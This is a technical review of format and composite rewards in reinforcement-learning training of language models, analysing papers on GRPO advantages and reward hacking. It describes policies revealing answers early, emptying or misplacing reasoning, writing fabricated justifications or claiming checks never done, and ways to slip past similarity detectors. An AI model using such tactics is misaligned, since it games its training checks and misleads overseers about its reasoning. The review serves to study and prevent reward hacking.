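Multiple-choice questions give less protection than logic puzzles. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model that remembers the relevant fact may need no written reasoning. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied two behaviours in this setting and credit an earlier project, Med-RLVR, with finding both.

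In the first case, the policy revealed the answer early. When asked how to treat a man with itchy, watery eyes, it wrote in its think block only that the most appropriate treatment was ketotifen eye drops, and then answered B. All the tags were in place. In the second case, the policy worked through the options step by step, but before the opening think tag.

Their composite reward subtracts a penalty for each behaviour:

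reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The correctness term is +1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. The formula does not define a value for a right answer in the wrong format. A fixed structure penalty applies when more than a set number of words precede the think block.

The early-answer penalty relies on a separate network that turns the text of the think block into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The code compares this vector with those of several giveaway phrases, such as "the correct answer is" and "the solution is B". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a think block scores 0.7. A correct response then earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, still more than the 0 that a careful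 response earns if it picks the wrong option. Because the similarity can't exceed 1, revealing a correct answer early never lowers the reward by more than half a point.

The detector can also err in both directions. It can penalize sound reasoning, which may well end with "we can conclude the answer is B". It can also miss an early answer if the policy surrounds the giveaway phrase with other medical text, because the comparison covers the whole block. An empty think block probably avoids both penalties, since it contains no such phrase and has no preamble before it. Reasoning inside the answer tags also avoids the structure penalty, which counts only the words before the think block.

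Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MedQA, an exam dataset. They tested the models on 200 MedQA questions and 200 questions from the health part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives the share of responses that their detectors flagged.

| Model and test | Original model | Fine-tuned without the penalties | Fine-tuned with the composite reward |
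|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro health | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MedQA | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro health | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The composite reward worked well with Qwen and poorly with Llama. On MedQA, the unfamiliar benchmark, Qwen's accuracy rose from 34% to 40%, while Llama's fell from 20% to 15% and its share of flagged responses rose. The original Qwen model scored 10% on MedQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the grader could not parse many of its answers.

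These rates come from the same detectors that set the penalties, so a policy that has learned to avoid the detectors would look as good as one that has learned to reason. A low rate is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. In a separate test with different thresholds, the detectors flagged 13% of responses for text before the think block and at most 1% for an early answer when the composite reward was not used. With the reward, they flagged 2% and 0%. Nearly all of the gain was in the placement of text, which a word count can measure, and the test provides little evidence about whether the similarity penalty works.

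Human raters preferred the trained Llama model to the original more than five times as often as the reverse. But the comparison left out the version fine-tuned without penalties, so the preference may come more from the fine-tuning than from the penalties. The researchers also had two language models judge responses, and the judges' scores for format adherence and for reward hacking were almost uncorrelated. A model-based judge may therefore be no more reliable at spotting sham reasoning than a list of phrases.

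### A penalty for an empty trace

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the empty block directly. It trains agents, models that act through software tools, to refuse harmful requests and handle risky ones safely. A checklist for each task yields a score from −1 to 1 for the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, the safety of its response and its helpfulness.

They subtract 0.6 if the reasoning in the final response is empty, because a policy may otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 are harmful requests, and a policy can learn to refuse most of those without thinking much. A refusal without reasoning can still meet every item on a checklist, whereas a policy that stopped reasoning in the puzzles of Xie and colleagues would have lost most of its accuracy reward.

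The penalty lowers the score of a perfect trajectory with no final reasoning to 0.4, the same as one with reasoning and a checklist score of 0.4. A trajectory that hits the token limit gets a flat −0.5, so an agent that finishes without reasoning and has a checklist score below 0.1 does worse than one that never finishes. The fixed penalty for missing EOS tokens in summarization had the same weakness.

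The penalty rules out only the response in the second row of the table of four responses. A think block that contains just "OK" is not empty, so it passes. The penalty also applies only to the final response, so an agent could call its tools without any reasoning and add a sentence at the end. Still, a policy that has to write something may go on to write something useful, particularly if it starts from long training in reasoning, as these models do and a base model does not.

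### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

A tag check can establish that there is text between the tags and that the answer comes after it, but not that the text produced the answer. Suppose two policies both output exactly the proper response from the table. One uses the sentence in its think block to reach 4, while the other would have answered 4 whatever the block contained. Any check based only on the text must give both the same score, however many conditions it includes.

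Placing the reasoning before the answer makes it possible for the reasoning to influence the answer, because the policy generates the answer with the reasoning as part of its input. But the input also includes the question, and the policy may settle on an answer from that alone. Bin Tarek and Beheshti, citing work by Turpin and colleagues, warn that models can pick up an answer from statistical patterns and then write a justification that looks logical but is essentially fabricated. This can happen even when the answer is correct, so a tag check can't establish that the reasoning influenced the answer, even with an accuracy reward added.

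Text that reads like careful work may also describe work the model never did. Zhao and colleagues examined the responses of three reasoning models to 80 logic problems each. They used another language model to label the errors and had a person audit a tenth of the labels. In many wrong responses, the model claimed to have made checks that it had not, for instance by stating that a condition held when it did not. All 20 of QwQ-32B's responses to one task, finding a minimal set of contradictory conditions, had this fault. These responses would pass tests for length, banned placeholders and reasoning vocabulary.

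To find out whether the think block matters, a developer has to intervene, for example by deleting or altering the reasoning and having the policy answer the same question again. If the answer to a seven-character puzzle stays correct with the reasoning gone, the policy did not need the text. If the answer changes, the text had some influence, though perhaps not through the steps it describes. This test requires new samples from the policy for every response it examines, so it takes far more compute than counting four tags.

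## When format earns reward by itself

After a tag check produces a format score, the developer has to combine it with the accuracy reward. If the two are added, a wrong answer can still receive some reward for its layout. Gating one component on the other prevents this, but a correct answer can then receive no reward because a tag is missing. The choice matters most on problems that the policy rarely solves.

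### Four responses under three rewards

Suppose the policy answers "What's 2+2?" four times. Two responses give 4 and two give 5, and in each pair one response has the required tags and the other doesn't. The extractor can read all four answers. Three rewards are worth comparing:

- The additive reward is accuracy plus format.
- The product reward is accuracy times format.
- The bonus reward is accuracy plus 0.2 for the right format, but accuracy gates the bonus, so a wrong answer can't earn it.

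Each cell of the table gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

| Response | Additive | Product | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well-formed | 2 → +1.41 | 1 → +1.73 | 1.2 → +1.17 |
| Correct, malformed | 1 → 0 | 0 → −0.58 | 1 → +0.81 |
| Wrong, well-formed | 1 → 0 | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → −0.99 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 → −1.41 | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → −0.99 |

The additive reward neither encourages nor discourages the correct answer without tags, the product reward discourages it as much as a wrong answer, and the bonus reward encourages it.

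The additive reward can fail to distinguish a correct answer from wrong ones. If one response is correct without tags and the other three are wrong with tags, all four earn 1 and the group provides no training signal. Reducing the weight of the format reward from 1 to 0.2 changes the rewards to 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives the correct response an advantage of +1.73. Under the product reward, all four responses earn 0, so the group again provides no training signal.

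When every answer in a group is correct, the three rewards have the same effect. If two of four responses have the tags, the totals are (2, 2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) or (1.2, 1.2, 1, 1), depending on the reward. GRPO normalizes each set to (+1, +1, −1, −1), so a bonus of 0.2 reinforces the tags as strongly as a full point would.

### Groups without a correct answer

Now suppose all four answers are wrong and two have the right tags. The product and bonus rewards give every response 0, so there is no update. The additive reward gives 1, 1, 0, 0, which produces advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1, so the policy learns to write the tags but nothing about the problem.

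A smaller weight doesn't reduce this effect, because rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 produce the same advantages as larger rewards in the same pattern. Even the 0.05 weight that Zhao and colleagues gave each tag check would cancel out in such a group.

Groups like this are common on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a group of eight contains no correct answer about 66% of the time. At 1% the figure is 92%.

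In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes runs that look healthy because the total reward is rising, even though only the format reward has climbed to 1 and accuracy remains at 0. According to Verma, this pattern causes the most common complaint in the community threads the book surveys, usually from someone asking whether it is a bug. Verma answers that the policy has learned what the reward made easy to learn. Verma describes the pattern in general terms, without naming a model or dataset.

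Verma's fix is to multiply the format term into the reward instead of adding it, so that a well-formatted wrong answer scores about as badly as a malformed one. This removes the false sign of progress, but it can't teach the policy to solve problems it never gets right. With the additive reward, a group of wrong answers provides a signal until every response has the tags, at which point the format term drops out of the advantages. With the product reward, the same group provides no signal from the start, so the policy doesn't learn the tags either. The additive reward is therefore better for such a policy if the extractor needs those tags.

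Verma acknowledges the limit when discussing a later gate. If correctness is near zero on almost every rollout, the gate blocks all the other rewards too. Verma suggests fine-tuning the model on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

### When other rewards compete with correctness

Writing a pair of tags rarely prevents a policy from solving a problem. Gating should matter more when the easy reward leads the policy away from correct answers, as it does in Verma's search agent.

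Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The main term was F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. A second term rewarded answers supported by the retrieved passages. The other three penalized too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Only the last penalty concerns format, so the case is evidence about additive rewards in general.

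At step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected truncation and doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the form of the reward was at fault, because the agent could raise its total reward without answering correctly, however the reward's components were weighted.

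The replacement lets F1 gate the other four terms:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (support − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. But in a later comparison, a run with the plain sum did worse but did not collapse, so the lack of a gate may not fully explain the earlier collapse.

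The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether its tool calls were malformed or clean. If the penalties on a perfect answer exceed its support term by more than about 1.37, that answer scores below 0, which is worse than a wrong answer. A developer who uses this formula should therefore cap the penalties.

Verma chose a smooth gate so that a nearly correct answer would still get some credit for good behaviour. Smooth and hard gates are equivalent if accuracy can only be 0 or 1. The bonus reward in the table, for example, is then the same as accuracy × (1 + 0.2 × format). *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proves this equivalence for rewards on response length. In its experiments with graded rewards from a reward model, hard gates at several thresholds led to lower task reward than multiplication and made responses too short.

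### Lower weights or a gate

When an easy reward crowds out a hard one, developers often start by reducing the easy reward's weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this at NVIDIA in *GDPO*, training a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They gave one reward for a correct answer and another, which was easier to earn, for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped.

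Under GRPO, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only when the weight was reduced to 0.25. The cancellation shown above is probably part of the reason, since the weight has no effect in any group where only length varies.

This can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that lowering the length weight to 0.5 also had little effect under their algorithm GDPO, which should preserve the weights better. GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by their weights, adds them, and rescales the totals across the whole batch. If all answers in a group are wrong and two have the right format, a format weight of 0.2 gives +0.2 and −0.2 before the batch rescaling, whereas GRPO would give +1 and −1.

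(GDPO doesn't rescue the hidden correct answer from the first example. Liu and colleagues give a similar group, in which each response earns exactly one of two rewards, as a case their method handles better. With equal weights, though, the two normalized rewards are exact negatives of each other and still add up to zero.)

They then made the length reward conditional on correctness. On AIME, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. The change did shift priority to correctness, but the share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, accuracy under GRPO fell by about a point. The same condition on a format reward may bring a smaller gain, since long reasoning often helps on hard problems, while adding tags usually has no drawback.

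The tool-calling experiment used a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, 5% of the model's responses had the correct format. GRPO raised this to 76% and GDPO to 81%. With a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it fell to 0%, although accuracy on the task was close to that of ordinary GRPO.

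Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the different scales of the two rewards may also explain it. When correctness is tied within a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges a one-point difference in format to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, one point of format stays small next to a six-point range of correctness. The same division that makes low weights ineffective may therefore also allow a policy to learn a format worth few points.

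Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) directly compared additive and gated format rewards in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, a study of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They trained Qwen3-8B to write an answer, an analysis of its confidence, and a final slot from which the code reads a probability. A response has the right format if all three parts are present and readable. Accuracy on mathematics was 75.3% with the additive reward, 71.4% when format gated the accuracy reward, and 72.3% with no format reward for the answer.

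Each figure comes from one run. Fan and colleagues repeated the runs in their main comparison, where the margins of error were around one point, so a four-point gap is unlikely to be only noise, but more runs are needed to confirm it. On code, the additive reward was only competitive. A plausible explanation for the mathematics result, illustrated by the worked group, is that this kind of gate discourages correct answers with a broken layout. The experiment doesn't test the opposite gate, in which format earns reward only when the answer is correct. The result agrees with Lu and colleagues' advice to keep format rewards simple and additive.

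### The CAS reward

A developer may want to keep every correct answer above every wrong one and still give a weak policy some credit for format. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, use such a reward to train search agents. They add an adjustment for format to an accuracy reward of 0 or 1, which produces five possible totals:

- 1 for a correct answer in a valid format
- 0.8 for a correct answer in a malformed response
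- 0.2 for a wrong answer in a valid format
- 0.1 for a wrong answer in a malformed response that still has its answer tags
- 0 for a malformed response without answer tags

The formula behind these totals looks conditional. It subtracts 0.2 from correct answers with a format error, which Zhu and colleagues present as a guard against reward hacking, and gives wrong answers a small bonus instead. But apart from the partial credit of 0.1, the algebra reduces to

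reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

The reward's overall scale doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, so this is the same as an additive reward with a format weight of 0.25. For the four responses to "What's 2+2?", with no answer tags in the last one, the advantages are +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. The correct answer without valid tags now gets a clearly positive advantage, which it didn't get at a weight of 1.

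When no response in a group is correct, the CAS reward still trains the model on format alone. The 0.1 for answer tags makes this possible even when no response has a fully valid format, which may help a model just starting to learn the layout. The reward's weights are a compromise, and its format points don't depend on the answer being correct. Zhu and colleagues report higher accuracy than an earlier search agent, but their system also changes how the agent retrieves documents and how much each rollout counts in training, so the gain isn't evidence about the reward.

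### A reward that makes reasoning optional

All of these rewards assume one correct format. In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the reward accepts several. Their strict reward required a think block followed by an answer block containing a boxed answer. Their composite reward also accepted any number of alternating think and answer blocks, or an answer block with no think block. They expected the policy to use this freedom to think more on harder problems.

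Sanyal and colleagues trained six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on math, code and logic tasks. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and REINFORCE++, a simpler method that here sampled one response per prompt. They report that in every run with the composite reward, the policy ended up writing only an answer block.

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, rStar-Coder of competition programming problems, and ReClor of reading passages that require logical deduction. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5 7B reached 92.4% accuracy with the strict reward and 85.5% with the composite reward. The table gives the strict-reward accuracy minus the composite-reward accuracy for every model and task, in percentage points.

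| Model | GSM8K | rStar-Coder | ReClor | Planning-Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.7 | +2.3 | +3.8 | +2.4 |
| Yi 6B | +1.3 | +4.6 | +3.3 | +3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | +6.9 | −0.4 | +6.3 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +3.3 | +4.9 | +5.6 | +4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +4.7 | +1.4 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +8.2 | +3.8 | +4.3 | +4.7 |

The strict reward gave higher accuracy in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 24 was 3.6 points. Sanyal and colleagues call the results "notably mixed" in a caption, but in the text they claim a substantial gap on GSM8K for all models, which is wrong for Gemma-3 4B. They also give Qwen's gap on GSM8K as 7.1 points, although their accuracy figures differ by 6.9.

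The figures have no error bars. The researchers estimate about 7.5 GPU hours for a typical run and 200 for the entire study, which is enough for about 27 runs. The 24 comparisons alone use 48 results, so the researchers can't have repeated many runs.

The composite reward explicitly accepts an answer block alone, so a policy can drop its think block without breaking any rule. Surprisingly, the policy did so even though this lowered its accuracy. In the previous section, the accuracy reward seemed to keep the think block in place in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in the puzzles of Xie and colleagues, but it didn't do so here.

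The size of the rewards may explain why. A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong or unreadable one −5. An accepted format earned another 3 and any other format −4, whether or not the answer was correct. Qwen's 6.9-percentage-point drop in accuracy on GSM8K therefore lowers the average reward by 0.069 × 8, or about 0.55 points per response. Passing the format check is worth 7 points more than failing it, so the answer-only layout would make up the entire loss if it passed 8 percentage points more often than the layout with a think block. This is possible early in training because fewer tags leave fewer chances for an error. The shortcut could then have earned more reward, which would explain it without a general bias toward simplicity.

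The prompts are another possible cause. With the strict reward, the system prompt required the model to think first. With the composite reward, it gave the model the option to think if it was "not comfortable answering the question". The researchers consider this wording neutral, but it makes answering without thinking the default. Since the prompt and reward changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

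It is also unclear how much reasoning disappeared. The paper prints three pairs of sample responses from Qwen. In two of them, the model trained with the composite reward reasons inside the answer tags, and in the third it writes only a number. Most tag checks accept this misplaced reasoning. The strictly trained model gets all three problems right, and the composite-reward model gets all three wrong. Three chosen examples can't establish a rate, but they show that a response classed as "answer-only" by its tags can still contain written reasoning.

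### Nested formats and larger rewards

In a second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave equal rewards for three increasingly complex formats. The easy format required a boxed answer anywhere in the response. The medium format required the box to be inside answer tags, and the hard format also required a think block before those tags. A response in the hard format therefore met all three requirements and received all three rewards.

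According to the results section and the figure's caption, the reward for the easy format rose first and levelled off after 200 to 300 steps. The medium format followed, then the hard one. In the introduction, however, the researchers write that the policy never learned the hardest format. The results section's account is more credible because it gives the order and timing of the curves, although the researchers also write there that training ended in the "minimally compliant" structure.

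The design partly explains this order. Every response that satisfies the hard format also satisfies the easy one, so the easy curve can never be below the hard curve. Sampling probably explains much of the rest. GRPO can only reinforce a layout that appears in the group, and the researchers sampled five responses per prompt. If the starting model produces the full layout once in 100 responses, only about one group in 20 contains an example. A box is much more common, so GRPO can reinforce it far more often.

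By the same reasoning, a larger reward should help only after the full layout begins to appear. Sanyal and colleagues tested rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for the easy, medium and hard formats. The policy again learned the easy format first, while the other two hardly improved for 150 to 200 steps and then rose together. In the abstract, they claim that the collapse persists even when the reward for the hard format is four times as large. Their description of this experiment supports only a delay, because the policy did eventually learn the hard format. With the larger reward, the hard format also no longer lagged behind the medium one.

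A third experiment made the three formats mutually exclusive and rewarded them equally. Every run converged on the easy format and never learned the other two, so here the policy did abandon the think and answer tags that the prompt asked for.

The easy format in this test was any response that ended with a boxed answer. It allowed reasoning of any length before the box, with or without think tags, and many models already write mathematics this way. When layouts earn equal rewards, the one that is most common at the start of training gets the most reinforcement and can displace the others. The result is good evidence that a format reward won't preserve an uncommon layout if a common one earns the same reward, but it doesn't show that training suppresses reasoning.

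### The KL penalty and the shortcut

Sanyal and colleagues also varied the KL penalty under the composite reward. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy moved far from the starting model, its responses became short, and its reward rose. With a coefficient of 0.3, it stayed closer to the starting model and earned less reward. In another run, the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at about step 600, the reward rose soon after, and response length fell steeply.

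They conclude that a model can reach the shortcut only if it is free to move away from the starting model. Comparing the two coefficients supports this better than the jump in divergence does, because any large change in behaviour raises the divergence. The finding also limits their main claim, because if the run with the stronger penalty never reached the shortcut, the collapse to an answer block can't have occurred in every run with the composite reward.

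It also complicates the idea of a path of least resistance, because the policy needed hundreds of steps and a large departure from its starting behaviour to reach the supposedly easy solution. The easy layout here was only the one with the fewest requirements, whereas in the experiment with exclusive formats it was probably the familiar one. The researchers define the easiest path as the one with the strongest and most stable training signal, but they infer that strength from what the policy learns. An independent test would measure how often the starting model produces each layout and how often each one passes the check, then use those rates to predict the outcome before training.

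## Does a format reward improve reasoning, or only make answers readable to the grader?

Developers who run RL directly on a base model disagree about whether they need a format reward. Some found that penalizing answers without a box ruined training. Others used no format reward, and the policy learned the format anyway. Yet a reward for format alone has produced most of the improvement that comes from rewarding correct answers. Part of that improvement may simply be that the grader can read more of the answers.

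### How boxing answers can look like learning mathematics

If a grader counts unreadable answers as wrong, then

measured accuracy = share of readable responses × accuracy of the readable ones

Suppose a base model solves 60% of a set of problems but boxes only half of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. The table shows two possible training runs for this hypothetical model.

| Model | Problems solved | Answers boxed | Score if only boxes count | Score if any answer counts |
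|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Learned only to box | 60% | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| Learned to box and to solve more | 70% | 95% | 66.5% | 70% |

The strict score nearly doubles when the model learns to box its answers, although it solves no more problems. In the last row the strict score is 36.5 points above its starting value, but the real improvement is 10 points. A model that boxed 95% of its answers from the start could gain only 3 points from better boxing, so the risk of mistaking better formatting for better reasoning is greatest with base models, which have had no training in following instructions.

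### Training on format alone

One way to find out what format contributes is to reward format alone. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with GRPO. A response earned 1 if it had a box containing valid mathematical notation, and 0 otherwise. An empty box fails, as does `\boxed{x +* 2}`, but `\boxed{1}` passes whatever the question. A second run used an ordinary accuracy reward.

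The two runs improved at almost the same rate for about the first 15 steps, and Xin and colleagues report that about 85% of the total improvement came in this phase. The format-only run had barely improved further after 100 steps. Averaged over three benchmarks, the base model scored 36.6%, the format-only model 51.6% and the model with the accuracy reward 53.0%. The format reward therefore produced 15.0 of the 16.4 points gained with the accuracy reward, without using any reference answers.

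A separate test on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, measured how often responses were correct and how often they had a valid format. The last column below divides the first rate by the second, which gives the accuracy of the readable responses, provided that every answer marked correct was in a valid box.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct | Valid format | Correct ÷ valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.7% | 87.3% | 70.7% |
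| GRPO, accuracy reward | 74.0% | 95.0% | 77.9% |
| GRPO, format reward only | 70.1% | 96.3% | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned on its own well-formatted responses | 71.3% | 95.0% | 75.1% |
| Fine-tuned on reference solutions | 51.3% | 88.7% | 57.8% |

If the accuracy of readable responses had stayed at 70.7%, better formatting alone would have raised the model trained with only the format reward to 68.1%, which accounts for 6.4 of the 8.4 points it gained. The same calculation accounts for only 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained with the accuracy reward, so more than half of that gain needs another explanation, such as better mathematics. This split is rough, because readability explains less if the base model mostly failed to box its answers on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

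The arithmetic of GRPO also explains why the format-only run levelled off. Each problem gets a group of eight responses, and a group provides no signal if all eight pass the format check. Assuming every problem has the same pass rate, this would happen in about 34% of groups when 87.3% of responses have a valid format, and in about 74% when 96.3% do. The lack of signal may also be why the policy did not end up answering `\boxed{1}` to everything. The reward would have allowed it, but a policy that already boxes its answers earns no extra reward by dropping the solution.

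Xin and colleagues then added a length reward, so that well-formatted responses in the same group could receive different rewards. This reward peaks at half the length limit. The average score rose to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for the accuracy reward. Responses became shorter in the first 30 steps under all three rewards, but with the length reward they later grew again and contained more words associated with checking and reconsidering. Better boxing is unlikely to explain the five-point gain over the format-only model, because that model already boxed nearly all its answers. The lead over the accuracy reward is less certain, since on AIME 2024, for example, it amounts to two problems out of 30.

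The researchers conclude that RL mostly activates abilities the base model already has. Two other explanations could apply to Qwen models in particular. One is that the models saw the test problems during pre-training. However, the format reward also raised the average on three benchmarks that the researchers consider uncontaminated, from 5.2% to 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for the accuracy reward. The other is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability and can favour the model's existing behaviour. Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards improved results, probably because of clipping. With clipping switched off, the combined format and length reward still reached 55.0%.

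### Other models and an unfamiliar prompt

Outside the Qwen family, a format reward alone was a less reliable substitute for an accuracy reward. The table gives average scores on the same three benchmarks, and the last column shows how much of the accuracy reward's gain the format reward achieved.

| Model | Before RL | Format reward | Accuracy reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
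| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |

On MATH500, the format reward raised Mathstral's score only from 51.4% to 52.0%, while the accuracy reward raised it to 61.8%. The format reward may have helped so little because the grader could already read Mathstral's answers.

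DeepSeek-Math-7B, by contrast, scored 1.0% on MATH500 before training and 22.4% after training with the accuracy reward. But Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, measured the untrained model at 19.4%. Xin and colleagues had used Qwen's chat template for every model, even though DeepSeek-Math-7B comes from a different developer. Most of its apparent gain may therefore be recovery from an unfamiliar prompt. The two papers' scores differ less for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 50.8% in one and 63.6% in the other. Other differences between the set-ups, such as the length limit, may also contribute to these gaps.

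### When a missing box costs a point

Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with GRPO, each on about 8,000 problems. They normally gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format reward. All ten models improved. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six benchmarks, for example, rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

They compared this with a reward that gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its responses became much shorter.

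The researchers' explanation is that many base models can't yet follow the format, so the penalty punishes correct attempts. The next table shows this for an invented group of four responses, giving each one's reward and then its GRPO advantage.

| Response | Correctness only | −1 without a box |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box | 1 → +1.00 | −1 → −0.58 |
| Correct, no box | 1 → +1.00 | −1 → −0.58 |
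| Wrong, boxed | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → +1.73 |
| Wrong, no box | 0 → −1.00 | −1 → −0.58 |

With the penalty, the update discourages the two correct solutions and reinforces the wrong one, so a policy that has found a working method becomes less likely to use it again.

The reason Llama's responses grew longer is less obvious. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to the model optimizing for the format instead of learning to answer correctly, but another of their experiments suggests a simpler cause. When they trained Mistral-7B on problems that were too hard for it, its responses also grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training broke down. In both cases few responses could have earned a positive reward, so the format penalty may have had the same effect as using much harder problems.

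This can't be what happened to Qwen, which already used the format. Truncation may have played a part, since a response that reaches the length limit has no box and gets −1, while a short wrong answer gets 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that long reasoning solves 20% of problems but hits the limit on 10%, and short reasoning solves 15% and always finishes. Under the normal reward, long reasoning earns more on average, 0.20 compared with 0.15. The penalty lowers its average to 0.10 and leaves short reasoning unchanged. The policy would then learn to reason less, as Qwen did, and lose accuracy. Checking how often Qwen's responses hit the limit would test this explanation.

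The experiment used one penalty size and two models. It is good evidence against a reward that ranks a boxed wrong answer above an unboxed correct one, at least for a model that rarely uses boxes. It provides little evidence about a small format bonus, which would still rank correct answers above wrong ones. Lu and colleagues found that such bonuses helped keep their training stable.

### Leaving the format to the extractor

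Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, left out the format reward. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. They used PPO, which is older than GRPO and compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group mean. To their surprise, the base model often produced the requested format from the start, and early in training it learned to do so consistently.

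The larger model outperformed one that DeepSeek-AI had trained from the same base with its R1-Zero method on three benchmarks, and it needed only a tenth of the training steps. Hu and colleagues conclude that a simple reward is sufficient and optimal, because it leaves no room for reward hacking. The comparison doesn't establish this, since the two models were also trained with different algorithms and data.

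Their set-up also had a format requirement. The prompt describes the think and answer tags, repeats the instruction to use the answer tags, and ends with an opening think tag, so the policy has one fewer tag to produce. The code extracts the answer only from between the answer tags, so a correct answer without them gets 0, as it does under the product reward in the previous section. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn a format without a separate reward for it, but not that it can do so when the format has no effect on its reward.

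Like the requirement that harmed Llama, this one gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong layout. But the lowest reward is 0, so a wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one. Hu and colleagues also sampled 64 responses per problem, while Zeng and colleagues sampled eight. Suppose 5% of a weak model's responses have the right format and half of those are correct. The chance of at least one rewarded response is then about 80% with 64 samples and 18% with eight. A policy that follows the format more often at the start of training, as Qwen does, is more likely to produce a rewarded response from the same number of samples.

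*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has no format reward either, although its format is more demanding. The model reasons in rounds. At the end of each round it writes a summary between tags, and the next round starts from only the question and that summary. In the last round it writes a conclusion instead. If the code can't find a valid summary, the rollout ends and the grader checks whatever the model wrote last. If the model breaks a tag in the second of four planned rounds, it never gets to its answer and usually loses the whole reward, so a separate penalty for the broken tag would add little.

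One version of the reward is also higher for solving a problem in fewer rounds. With a maximum of five rounds, a correct answer earns 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. Only correct answers receive this bonus, so the policy can't increase its reward by breaking its format to stop early.

This works partly because Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the model before RL, using long solutions that they had rewritten in the new format. After fine-tuning, the model could produce valid summaries, but not especially good ones. When they replaced its summaries with those of another model, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.5% to 32.4%. After RL, the same replacement lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%. The reward for final answers had evidently improved the model's summaries, or at least made them suit the model better, which a check for tags could not have measured.

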